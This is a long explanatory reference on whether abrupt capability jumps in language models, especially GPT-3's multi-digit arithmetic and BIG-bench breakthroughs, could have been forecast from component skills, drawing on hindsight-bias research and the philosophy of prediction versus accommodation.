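# Hindsight in explanations of AI capability jumps: could the component skills have been named beforehand?

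## Capability jumps, component skills and hindsight

Large language models are computer programs trained to predict the next word of a text, and they acquire many other abilities during training. Most of these abilities improve gradually as models get larger, but some appear abruptly. Arithmetic with small numbers is an often cited case. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family of 2020, the smaller models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, while the model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored well above chance.

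In 2023, researchers at Stanford University gave models partial credit by counting the wrong digits in each answer, and the jump disappeared. Performance on individual digits had been improving smoothly. A sum is correct only when every digit is correct, so steady progress on digits shows up as sudden progress on whole sums. This explanation makes the jump seem easy to foresee, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes in an explainer that the smoother measures came only after the jumps had been discovered.

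That order of events matters to developers and governments because they would like to know, before a model exists, whether it will be able to find and exploit flaws in critical software. An explanation produced after the fact helps them only if someone can give a similar one for an ability that no model has yet. Could anyone have named the component skills, and the rule for combining them, before the jump?

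### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The GPT-3 model that first did well at arithmetic took about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs to train. A capability jump is a large rise in performance on a task over a small change in model size, training or release date. "Small" is used loosely here, because graphs usually show compute on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold increase is a single step.

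A component skill is a narrower ability that someone thinks a task requires and that testers can measure separately, such as getting the last digit of a sum right. Splitting a task into such skills is a post-hoc decomposition if people do it after seeing the jump, and a prospective decomposition if they write it down before anyone knows the result. Both kinds need a combination rule, which is a formula that predicts performance on the whole task from performance on the components. For a sum, the rule is that all the digits must be right. There is no obvious rule for a task such as running a company's accounts.

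After a capability jump has been broken down into component skills, people can easily assume that the same breakdown was available beforehand. We can call this tendency "hindsight decomposition bias", though that is a descriptive label, not an established term in psychology.

### Abilities that smaller models do not show

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues make the best-known claim that some jumps are hard to predict. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. Their examples include the arithmetic test, answering questions in Persian, unscrambling the letters of a word, and the benefit that models get from writing out intermediate steps. They argue that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating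 the performance of smaller models.

This claim applies only to extrapolating from scores on the task itself. If those scores are flat at zero, extending the curve gives only more zeros. But if small models were steadily improving at something the task depends on, a forecaster tracking that improvement might have seen the jump coming. Wei and colleagues leave this possibility open, and any forecast based on component skills would have to rely on it.

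They also warn that an ability's threshold is not fixed. Google's LaMDA models rose above chance on the arithmetic test only at about 10^23 FLOPs, roughly five times the compute GPT-3 needed, and better training data could lower a threshold. A correct list of component skills would therefore not be enough to predict when an ability will appear or at what model size. A forecaster would still have to measure those skills in each new family of models.

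In one historical case, people named a missing ingredient early, but models turned out not to need it. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell when a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3, trained with around 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, and it scored above chance without the proposed change. If someone had built the two-directional model first and it had succeeded, people would probably now regard the suggestion as foresight.

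The computer scientist Boaz Barak described the difficulty with decompositions in a December 2023 blog post, *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He accepts much of the Stanford explanation and illustrates it with an athlete who jumps a little higher each month. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short stretch of that progress. Success rates rise in a similar way when a task requires several successes together. If ten coins each have a 50% chance of landing heads, all ten land heads about once in a thousand tries. At 80% they do so in about 11% of tries, and at 95% in about 60%. Barak observes that long chains of reasoning have this structure, since one wrong step can throw off everything after it.

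The coin example is easy because we know there are ten coins and all must land heads. Barak objects that we may not know how to break many real tasks into simpler predictable parts, "especially not before we solve the task". A developer might then forecast precisely how well a planned model will predict text, but not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

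CSET gives planning a biological attack as an example of a task without obvious parts. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had groups of researchers spend hundreds of hours devising such plans, some with the help of a language model and some without, and then had the plans scored. The models of the time did not appear to help. CSET says there may be an easily measured quantity that rises smoothly from model to model and could be used to predict the scale at which such an experiment would start to show an effect, but that developing this measure would not be straightforward.

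Barak's objection concerns what people know at a given time, so even an excellent decomposition produced afterwards cannot refute it. A list of components and a rule, both recorded beforehand, would count against it if they turned out to be right.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it, is a general reason to distrust the feeling that a jump was predictable. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. They count more than 800 papers on it, in fields as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis.

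The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One described the 1814 campaign between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes, different for each group, as the true one. The reported outcome was false for three of these groups. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description. The table gives the average answers of the English-speaking students, in groups of twenty.

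| Outcome | Probability according to students who had no report | Probability according to students who had read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events. Telling people that an outcome had happened raised the probability they assigned to it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increase was relatively larger for less expected outcomes. This is a problem for explanations of capability jumps, which attract attention because few people expected them.

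The students also rated how relevant each fact in the description had been to the outcome, which bears even more closely on component skills. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had not been told the outcome rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory. Knowing the outcome changed which facts looked like causes. Someone looking back at how a model gained a new capability is in much the same position, because they already know the outcome when they pick which of the many earlier test results mattered.

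In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated reported outcomes 9.2 points higher on average, which was not significantly less than the earlier 10.8, although the effect for the Gurkha campaign was weak this time. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed how students who did not know it had answered, and their guesses showed much of the same hindsight effect. Fischhoff suggests that people who know an outcome may reason backwards from it, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees the wrong turnings near the entrance.

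Replications of the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, its entry in an atlas of repeated studies kept by the open-science group FORRT, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, the latest in 2025. The wider literature provides stronger evidence. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If judgements follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average person who knows the outcome above about 65% of those who do not. An older meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), found a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. The usual conversion for two equal groups turns this into about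 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 estimate. The bias is real and moderate, but it cannot show that any particular claim of predictability is false.

Explanations of AI progress resemble explanations of experimental results more than they resemble military history, so the relevant study is Paul Slovic and Fischhoff's from 1977. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all participants read how certain experiments worked. Some learned the actual results, while others considered the same results as hypothetical. The informed participants found the results less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if the experiment were repeated. Slovic and Fischhoff then asked informed participants to explain how the opposite result could have come about, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. FORRT's atlas entry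 for the study, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists one successful replication, with 608 participants and a mean effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

Munnich and colleagues also review work in which adding an explanation to the result increased hindsight bias. In a 1995 study, participants read about research on teaching methods. They were given either the true finding or its opposite, with or without a reason, and findings that came with a reason seemed more obvious. Munnich and colleagues tried to produce both effects with 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students, and found little sign of either. They speculate that this was because every participant had to explain an alternative outcome before giving a rating. If so, that exercise may be an easy remedy. But Guilbault and colleagues found that, across the literature, studies that tried to reduce the bias did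 not show smaller effects.

No published study appears to have measured hindsight bias about AI capability jumps, but two recent papers come close. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) finds that a language model told to disregard an outcome in its training data does not forecast like a model that never had the information, but it doesn't test people. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people forecast 100 AI-related advances that had already happened, using the same evidence given to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The researchers told them to skip any advance they recognised. This makes sense in a forecasting test, but a study of hindsight would need to observe how knowing the outcome affects people's judgment.

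Such a study would not be hard to design. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen, and in the following months asked them to recall their predictions. When participants believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Researchers could do the same around the release of a new model. Forecasting records alone would not be enough to measure the bias, because they show how surprised people were, not how surprised they later remember being. Until someone runs such a study, the size of the bias among AI researchers is unknown. They know their field far better than Fischhoff's students knew Nepal, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task affects the size of the bias.

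Fischhoff returned to the topic in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), whose abstract warns that, in the extreme, the bias could lead to "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". The practical danger for AI forecasting is that if every past jump looks predictable in retrospect, people may trust their ability to foresee the next one without having tested it.

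### Predicting a fact and fitting a theory to it

Psychology explains why an explanation given after the result may seem better than it is. Philosophers of science have asked whether coming after the result makes an explanation any worse, and they distinguish prediction from accommodation. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) gives the definitions most writers now use. A hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and it predicts data if it fits them without such design.

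On these definitions, dates alone do not settle whether an explanation relies on hindsight. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein produced the general theory of relativity, but many philosophers say the theory predicted the drift because Einstein apparently did not use it in building the theory. Similarly, someone could derive the components of a task from textbooks on how people learn it, without using a model's result, and publish the list a month after the model had mastered the task. Outsiders can seldom check whether the result was used, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) says that theorists who already know a result may unconsciously tailor a theory to it. Dates matter mainly because a document dated before the result removes this doubt.

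What harm does tailoring do? For Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, the danger is overfitting. Real data contain noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can be bent to match the noise as well as the pattern. It then fits the past very well and the future badly. Statisticians have a standard guard against this, the Akaike information criterion, which in one form reads:

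score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score means better expected accuracy on new data. Each extra parameter subtracts one point from the score, so adding one is worthwhile only if it makes the observed data at least 2.7 times as probable.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator waits for all the data and builds a theory to fit. Whether Penny's theory is the better guide to the future depends on the circumstances. If both scientists arrived at the same theory, or if we can examine both theories and compare their scores, it makes no difference how each got there. The difference matters when we cannot see how the theories came about, or what they are. Penny's success is then evidence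 that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence for Annie.

Explanations of capability jumps mostly fall into this last class. People who explain a jump afterwards can choose the component skills, the benchmark that represents each one, and the level at which a skill counts as good enough. They seldom report the combinations they tried and dropped, so a reader cannot work out k. A single jump also gives them only about one number to fit, the scale at which it happened, and an explanation with one adjustable threshold can always match one number.

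Another problem is that researchers can choose among many possible components, and some will seem to fit by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's example of a study that compared many childhood training experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs to compare, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. AI researchers also have many benchmarks to compare. BIG-bench, the collection that supplied the arithmetic test, has more than 200. If scores on each had a 5% chance of rising shortly before some unrelated jump, about ten benchmarks would look like components of the new capability.

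An explanation proposed after the fact can still be true. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and held that a hypothesis gains its strength from the total evidence for it, regardless of when someone first proposed it. The philosopher Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with black and white tickets in unknown proportion. We draw a large number of tickets, replacing each one, and then propose that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in our sample. We built that hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. Mayo's own example is a class average, which fits the students' test scores because we calculated it from them, and is also correct.

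The digit-by-digit account of addition is partly like this. Its rule for combining skills comes from the test's scoring, which marks an answer wrong if any digit is wrong, and nobody had to adjust the rule to match where the jump occurred. Such an account is more credible than one that names five loosely related skills and leaves their weights open. Fischhoff also accepts that people can learn from outcomes. Someone who has seen four similar wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, can reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after learning that they won another.

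Evidence gathered after a capability jump can show that a task consists of certain component skills, but not that anyone could have known this beforehand. A true explanation that comes too late to predict one jump may still help predict the next, provided that someone commits to it before the next result is in.

### Four questions for the cases

Claims that a jump was predictable range from remarks made afterwards to forecasts with a date and a number. To compare them, this reference applies the same four questions to each of the eight cases that follow. The questions were written for this reference and are not an established test, but the reasoning behind them comes from Barak, Fischhoff, and Hitchcock and Sober.

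1. Did anyone name the component skills before the jump?
2. Could testers measure those skills on the models that existed at the time?
3. Had anyone fixed the combination rule in advance?
4. Did the components and the rule together yield a forecast that could have failed?

Naming is the easiest of these requirements to satisfy. A list that includes "reasoning", "planning" and "knowledge" will cover almost any task, and its author can claim afterwards to have named whatever mattered. The skills must therefore also be measured on earlier models, because a skill that no one can score until a model has mastered the whole task gives no warning. The rule for combining skills must be set in advance because even well-measured components allow different predictions. If a model succeeds at each of two skills 70% of the time, its success rate on a task that needs both could range from 40%, if the failures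 never overlap, to 70%, if the successes always coincide. It would be 49% if the successes were independent.

A forecast could have failed if some possible result would have counted against it. The clearest example is a preregistered forecast, where the forecaster records the prediction, method and scoring rule before the outcome exists. A backtest, which tests a forecasting method on later data withheld from it, is a weaker substitute. The person who designed the method may already know those data and can unintentionally favour a design that predicts them well. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that sincerely trying to ignore a known outcome may do little to remove its influence.

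The answers will often be partial, but a forecast can be good even when the answers are poor. Trend extrapolation, for example, continues a past curve without splitting the task into component skills, and it may still be accurate. Where it succeeds, the jump was predictable, but the prediction did not rely on component skills.

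## Multi-digit arithmetic explained digit by digit

Addition is the easiest capability jump to explain by its components, because schoolchildren learn how a sum splits into columns. In 2020, GPT-3's smaller versions could hardly do simple addition at all. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on it.

OpenAI reported the original scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its researchers wrote 2,000 random problems of each type, put a few worked examples in the prompt, and scored the answers by exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues used three-digit addition as their first example of an abrupt gain. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right,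 the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was not clear when or why such gains happen.

OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in its test and found only 17, so memorisation does not explain the model's correct answers. Its wrong answers also suggest that it was calculating, since it often made mistakes "such as not carrying a '1'".

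### From digits to whole sums

The Stanford explanation comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text. Suppose for now that each digit is one token. Schaeffer and colleagues start from the well-established finding that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters they write:

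loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

p = exp(−loss)

exact match ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

p is the probability of getting one token right, and L is the number of tokens in the answer. The second line follows from the definition of loss. The third line is the combination rule, which holds if mistakes on different tokens are independent. The table gives the results for five-digit answers.

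| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising digit accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the score for whole sums, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The number of wrong digits falls by one each time, so a graph of that number has no sudden jump.

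The size of the test also matters. A model with a digit accuracy of 0.2 would get about three five-digit answers in 10,000 right. On a test of 2,000 problems, it would score zero more often than not, and a reader would conclude that the model had no ability.

### The tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four publicly available OpenAI GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the edits needed to correct each one, performance improved steadily with size. With a larger set of problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the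 answer got longer, as p^L implies.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not run most other models with reported jumps, so they used published results from BIG-bench. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any jumps. In a list of jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the model's top choice is right and none otherwise. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, though it helps that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways. They also warn about selection. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are tens of thousands of combinations in which a jump could turn up by chance.

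The researchers also tried to produce capability jumps in image networks, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got a similar result by having networks classify several handwritten characters and giving credit only if every one was right.

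These experiments show that all-or-nothing scoring can turn smooth progress into a jump, but not that it did so for any particular language task. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Any jump can be divided into smooth factors

A curve similar to the steady progress on digits can be calculated from the jump alone, so that progress is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. Any success rate A equals the product of k equal factors of A^(1/k). Suppose the success rate on a task goes from 0.001 to 0.6. With k = 10, each factor rises from 0.50 to 0.95. With k = 100, each factor rises only from 0.933 to 0.995.

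The calculation is the same whether the task is adding numbers, diagnosing a disease or winning a court case. It doesn't require anyone to name the ten parts, and no possible result could contradict it, so it contains no information about the task. The same method can be applied to GPT-3's three-digit sums. If we treat every answer as three digits long, scores of 8% and 80% imply digit accuracies of 0.43 and 0.93, but we can calculate these figures without examining any of the digits.

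Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the mistakes in the models' actual answers. They found that models too small to get whole sums right still got more digits right than random guessing would. This is evidence because digit accuracy could have stayed at chance until whole sums began to come out right.

Separate measurement is also what makes components useful in a forecast. If the power law and the independence assumption both hold, then

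−ln(exact match) = L × (N/c)^α

Someone who knows the exact-match score at two model sizes can calculate it for every other size without knowing L, so dividing the answer into digits adds nothing to the forecast. Digit scores become useful when models are so weak that their exact-match scores are all zero, because their digit scores may still differ.

### Where independence fails

The formula p^L assumes that every digit in every problem has the same chance of being right, and that mistakes do not come in groups. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that independence "is not true", and in an appendix they call the constant error rate "empirically false". They defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

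The approximation can be poor because the score for whole sums depends on how often several mistakes fall in the same sum. OpenAI's published scores also allow a rough check of the assumption that the error rate is constant. The last column below shows the digit accuracy p at which p^L equals each score, assuming the answer has as many digits as the numbers being added.

| Numbers added | Exact match, full GPT-3 | Digit accuracy implied by p^L |
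|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 100% | 1.00 |
| Three digits | 80.2% | 0.93 |
| Four digits | 25.5% | 0.71 |
| Five digits | 9–10% | about 0.62 |

A constant error rate would give the same figure in every row. Applying the 0.93 from three-digit sums to four-digit ones would have predicted a score of about 75%, three times the actual score. Allowing for an extra leading digit in some answers hardly changes this. One likely reason for the lower accuracy on longer sums is that longer numbers are rarer in text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that success at arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers appear in text corpora.

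Carrying makes digits depend on one another. One of OpenAI's sample problems is 556 + 497 = 1053. A model that adds every column correctly but never carries would answer 943. Correcting that answer takes three edits, although the model lacks only one skill. The same model would get every digit right in 512 + 437 = 949, which needs no carrying.

Over random three-digit sums, this imaginary model would get about 69% of the columns and about 30% of the whole sums right. The cube of 0.69 is about 0.33, so p^L is close to the actual score even though its central assumption is false. If the model then learned to carry, its column score would jump from 69% to 100% at the same time as its whole-sum score jumped from 30% to 100%, so giving partial credit would not remove the jump. A good match between the formula and the data therefore does not show that the model learns individual digits. Carrying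 might be a better choice of component skill, and a test that counts wrong digits does not measure it separately.

Memorised or half-memorised problems can make the digits of an answer even more likely to be right or wrong together. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 when asked to add 12345678 and 87654321, but gave the same answer for 12345678 + 8765432. The correct answer to the second sum is 21111110, so all eight digits were wrong.

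Even L is uncertain. *Language Model Behavior* reports that models with a fixed vocabulary break large numbers into tokens in unpredictable ways, so a five-digit answer may not be five tokens. The vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA 3, for example, includes multi-digit tokens such as "147". A model with such tokens can write a three-digit answer in one step, in which case L is 1 and p^L is just p, so the formula no longer explains anything.

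Digits may still be the right unit inside a model that writes several digits at once. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate internal pathways for different digit positions, even in these models. But researchers found those pathways by examining models that could already add, and other models may work differently. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Google's small Gemma-2-2b model had not learned the general rules for addition that the study's researchers expected to find.

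### Jumps under partial credit

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022, before the Stanford paper. They suspected that exact match might hide gradual progress on long answers, so they rescored three BIG-bench tasks in which models write out an answer, using every metric the benchmark provides. Several of these metrics give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text. The jumps remained under every metric, and they concluded that exact match did not fully explain them.

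Schaeffer and colleagues answer part of this. BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit, but not in proportion to the number of correct tokens. BLEU combines the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words by multiplying them, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero. Even a three-word answer identical to the reference can score zero. In simulations, one version of ROUGE dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. A jump under these metrics is therefore compatible with smooth underlying progress. Their answer does not cover BLEURT, another partial-credit metric that Wei and colleagues used.

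Loss on the correct answer avoids this problem. Wei and colleagues measured it on six tasks and found that it improved among small models whose ordinary scores were flat, which is consistent with the Stanford account. But on three of the tasks, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where the jump occurred, so extending the earlier part of the curve would have underestimated the larger models' progress.

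In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Jason Wei responds to the mirage argument by objecting that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and not much use. The objection is fair about the ability's value, but it doesn't address whether anyone could have predicted the ability. Wei discusses that separately, saying that a smoother measure would be very significant if it let people predict exact match, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

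Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticize the choice of token edit distance in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. For 4237 + 5487 = 9724, a model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer but off by 7,000. They conclude that the measure rewards answers that look similar to the correct one instead of answers that are close in value. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to measure arithmetical ability, but a weaker objection to using it to measure a component skill, since a mistake in the thousands column affects only one column, however much it changes the total.

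The survey also points out that the Stanford graph for the larger test set uses a logarithmic scale for accuracy, on which a rise from under 10% to almost 100% looks modest. It questions the BIG-bench count as well, which relied on an "emergence score", roughly the total rise divided by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. By the survey's account, only scores above 100 qualified. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5. The cutoff seems strict, but the 92% figure came from Wei's labels and does not depend on it.

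*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the reply with the most new data. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at intervals during training. They used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. On both, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The threshold was the same when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option.

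Du and colleagues also explain why another continuous measure, the Brier score, can mislead. It is the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored several tasks with it, the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared. But a model's Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On four-option questions, a model with no knowledge of the answers averages 1.5 if it always gives option A a probability of 100%, and 0.75 if it gives every option 25%. Du and colleagues believe that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uninformed guessing, although this depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the score.

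The mirage account looks weaker for these multiple-choice tests than for arithmetic. Each answer is a single letter rather than a series of digits, so p^L, the chance of getting all L digits right, cannot explain the jump. The scoring rule also doesn't show which component skills an exam question requires.

Addition may also be less smooth than the Stanford account suggests. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks of each size to add, changing only the random starting point. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error measure. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually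 with size, so a series of models with one run at each size could show a sudden jump or a smooth rise by chance.

These were tiny networks with a special format for writing the sums, and nobody can afford to train a GPT-3 hundreds of times to see whether it behaves the same way. If it does, even a forecaster who measured digit accuracy perfectly on one small model could give only a probability that the next model would learn to add.

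### The four questions

The component skills had names long before the jump. School textbooks teach column addition and carrying, and OpenAI mentioned missed carries in the same paper that reported the scores. Testers could also have scored each digit separately on the models that existed at the time, since even a wrong answer to a sum usually contains digits to compare with the correct ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that were already old. Measuring carrying would have taken a little more work, such as comparing scores on sums with and without carries.

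The combination rule was only partly fixed in advance. Everyone knew that exact match required every digit to be right. But predicting accuracy from this also requires assuming that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and the resulting prediction is off by a factor of three on GPT-3's four-digit sums. A careful forecaster could have measured the error rate for each length of number separately, but would then have needed a separate trend for each.

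The Stanford paper contains limited predictions that could have failed. One was that a larger test would reveal some ability in small models that had seemed to have none, a result not yet known when the prediction was made. But the models already existed, and the jump had happened three years earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues cite no forecast of GPT-3's arithmetic based on the digit scores of smaller models, and Wei, who followed the subject closely, knew of no good evidence in 2023 that such forecasts worked. Someone could have made such a forecast in 2020, but it is hard to say how accurate it would have been, because the simplest version of the rule fails on OpenAI's own results.

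## BIG-bench, GPT-4 and forecasts made from smaller models

Unlike sums, most benchmark tasks have no obvious parts to name, so a forecaster needs some other sign that a jump is coming. One possible sign came from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks built by about 450 researchers from 132 institutions. In 2022 they reported results for models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of them, restates the pattern they saw. Performance improved gradually and predictably on tasks that mainly needed knowledge or memorisation. Sudden gains, which the group called breakthroughs, appeared in tasks that needed several steps or components, and in tasks with brittle metrics, meaning scoring rules such as exact match that give no credit for a near miss.

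### Picking out the tasks beforehand

A forecaster can check for both features before running any model, because the scoring rule is part of the task and counting the steps takes only some judgement. The pattern could have served as a warning if someone had known it beforehand, but the BIG-bench researchers found it by looking at tasks on which performance had already jumped.

A forecaster also needs to know how often tasks with several steps jump, which can't be worked out from the observation that tasks which jumped often had several steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 200 tasks jump, that 60 have several steps, and that 15 of the 20 jumps are among those 60. Three quarters of the jumps then fit the pattern, but a forecaster who predicts a jump for every task with several steps is wrong about 45 of the 60. Even for the 15 correct predictions, the forecaster would not know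 the model size at which the jump would happen.

*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) lists a BIG-bench test called Hindu knowledge among the tasks that jumped, although knowledge tasks were supposed to improve gradually. The test is multiple-choice, which could be called a brittle metric, but a definition of "brittle" that includes multiple choice would probably cover much of the benchmark. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), exact match, multiple choice and one measure of overlapping wording account for 93% of the scores that Ye, Fu and colleagues considered at one stage of their filtering. They think it is still hard to predict a breakthrough from a task's description alone.

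Researchers could have tested the pattern by running the next generation of models on tasks where performance was still flat in 2022. OpenAI lost that chance with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), parts of BIG-bench accidentally got into the training data, and the company left the benchmark out of its results.

### Predicting scores from other scores

Researchers have since developed methods that produce numbers, and have mostly checked them with backtests.

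Ye and colleagues treated the problem as filling gaps in a table. They collected 56,143 BIG-bench scores for 313 subtasks and 51 models from six families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. Each record contains the model family, the number of parameters, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on most of the records, then used it to predict the scores in the rest from the other four items.

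When Ye and colleagues hid records at random, the typical error was about 0.05 and the predictions explained about 95% of the variation in scores. For tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, they explained 94%. One of the most predictable tasks was a modified form of arithmetic that BIG-bench had marked as a breakthrough. Ye and colleagues suspect this was because the training records already contained the same jump, in another model family or with a different number of worked examples, but a forecaster facing a new capability has no such records.

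The study's appendix reports a harder test that is closer to a real forecast. In one run, the researchers hid every score of the largest GPT-3 model, which took about 13 times as much training compute as the next largest GPT-3. In a separate run, they hid every score of the largest PaLM model, which took about nine times as much as the next largest PaLM. The table gives the share of variation that the predictions explained, then their typical error in points out of 100.

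| Hidden model | Hidden scores not used at all | 10% of hidden scores used to choose the network's settings | 10% of hidden scores used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3 | 70%, 13 points | 82%, 10 points | 88%, 8 points |
| Largest PaLM | 15%, 27 points | 57%, 19 points | 68%, 17 points |

Only the first column of results resembles a forecast, and the forecast for PaLM is poor. A share of 0% would mean doing no better than giving every task PaLM's average score. In another test, the researchers hid all the scores of some model families on some tasks. Overestimation was a common mistake, and the network sometimes predicted jumps that did not happen.

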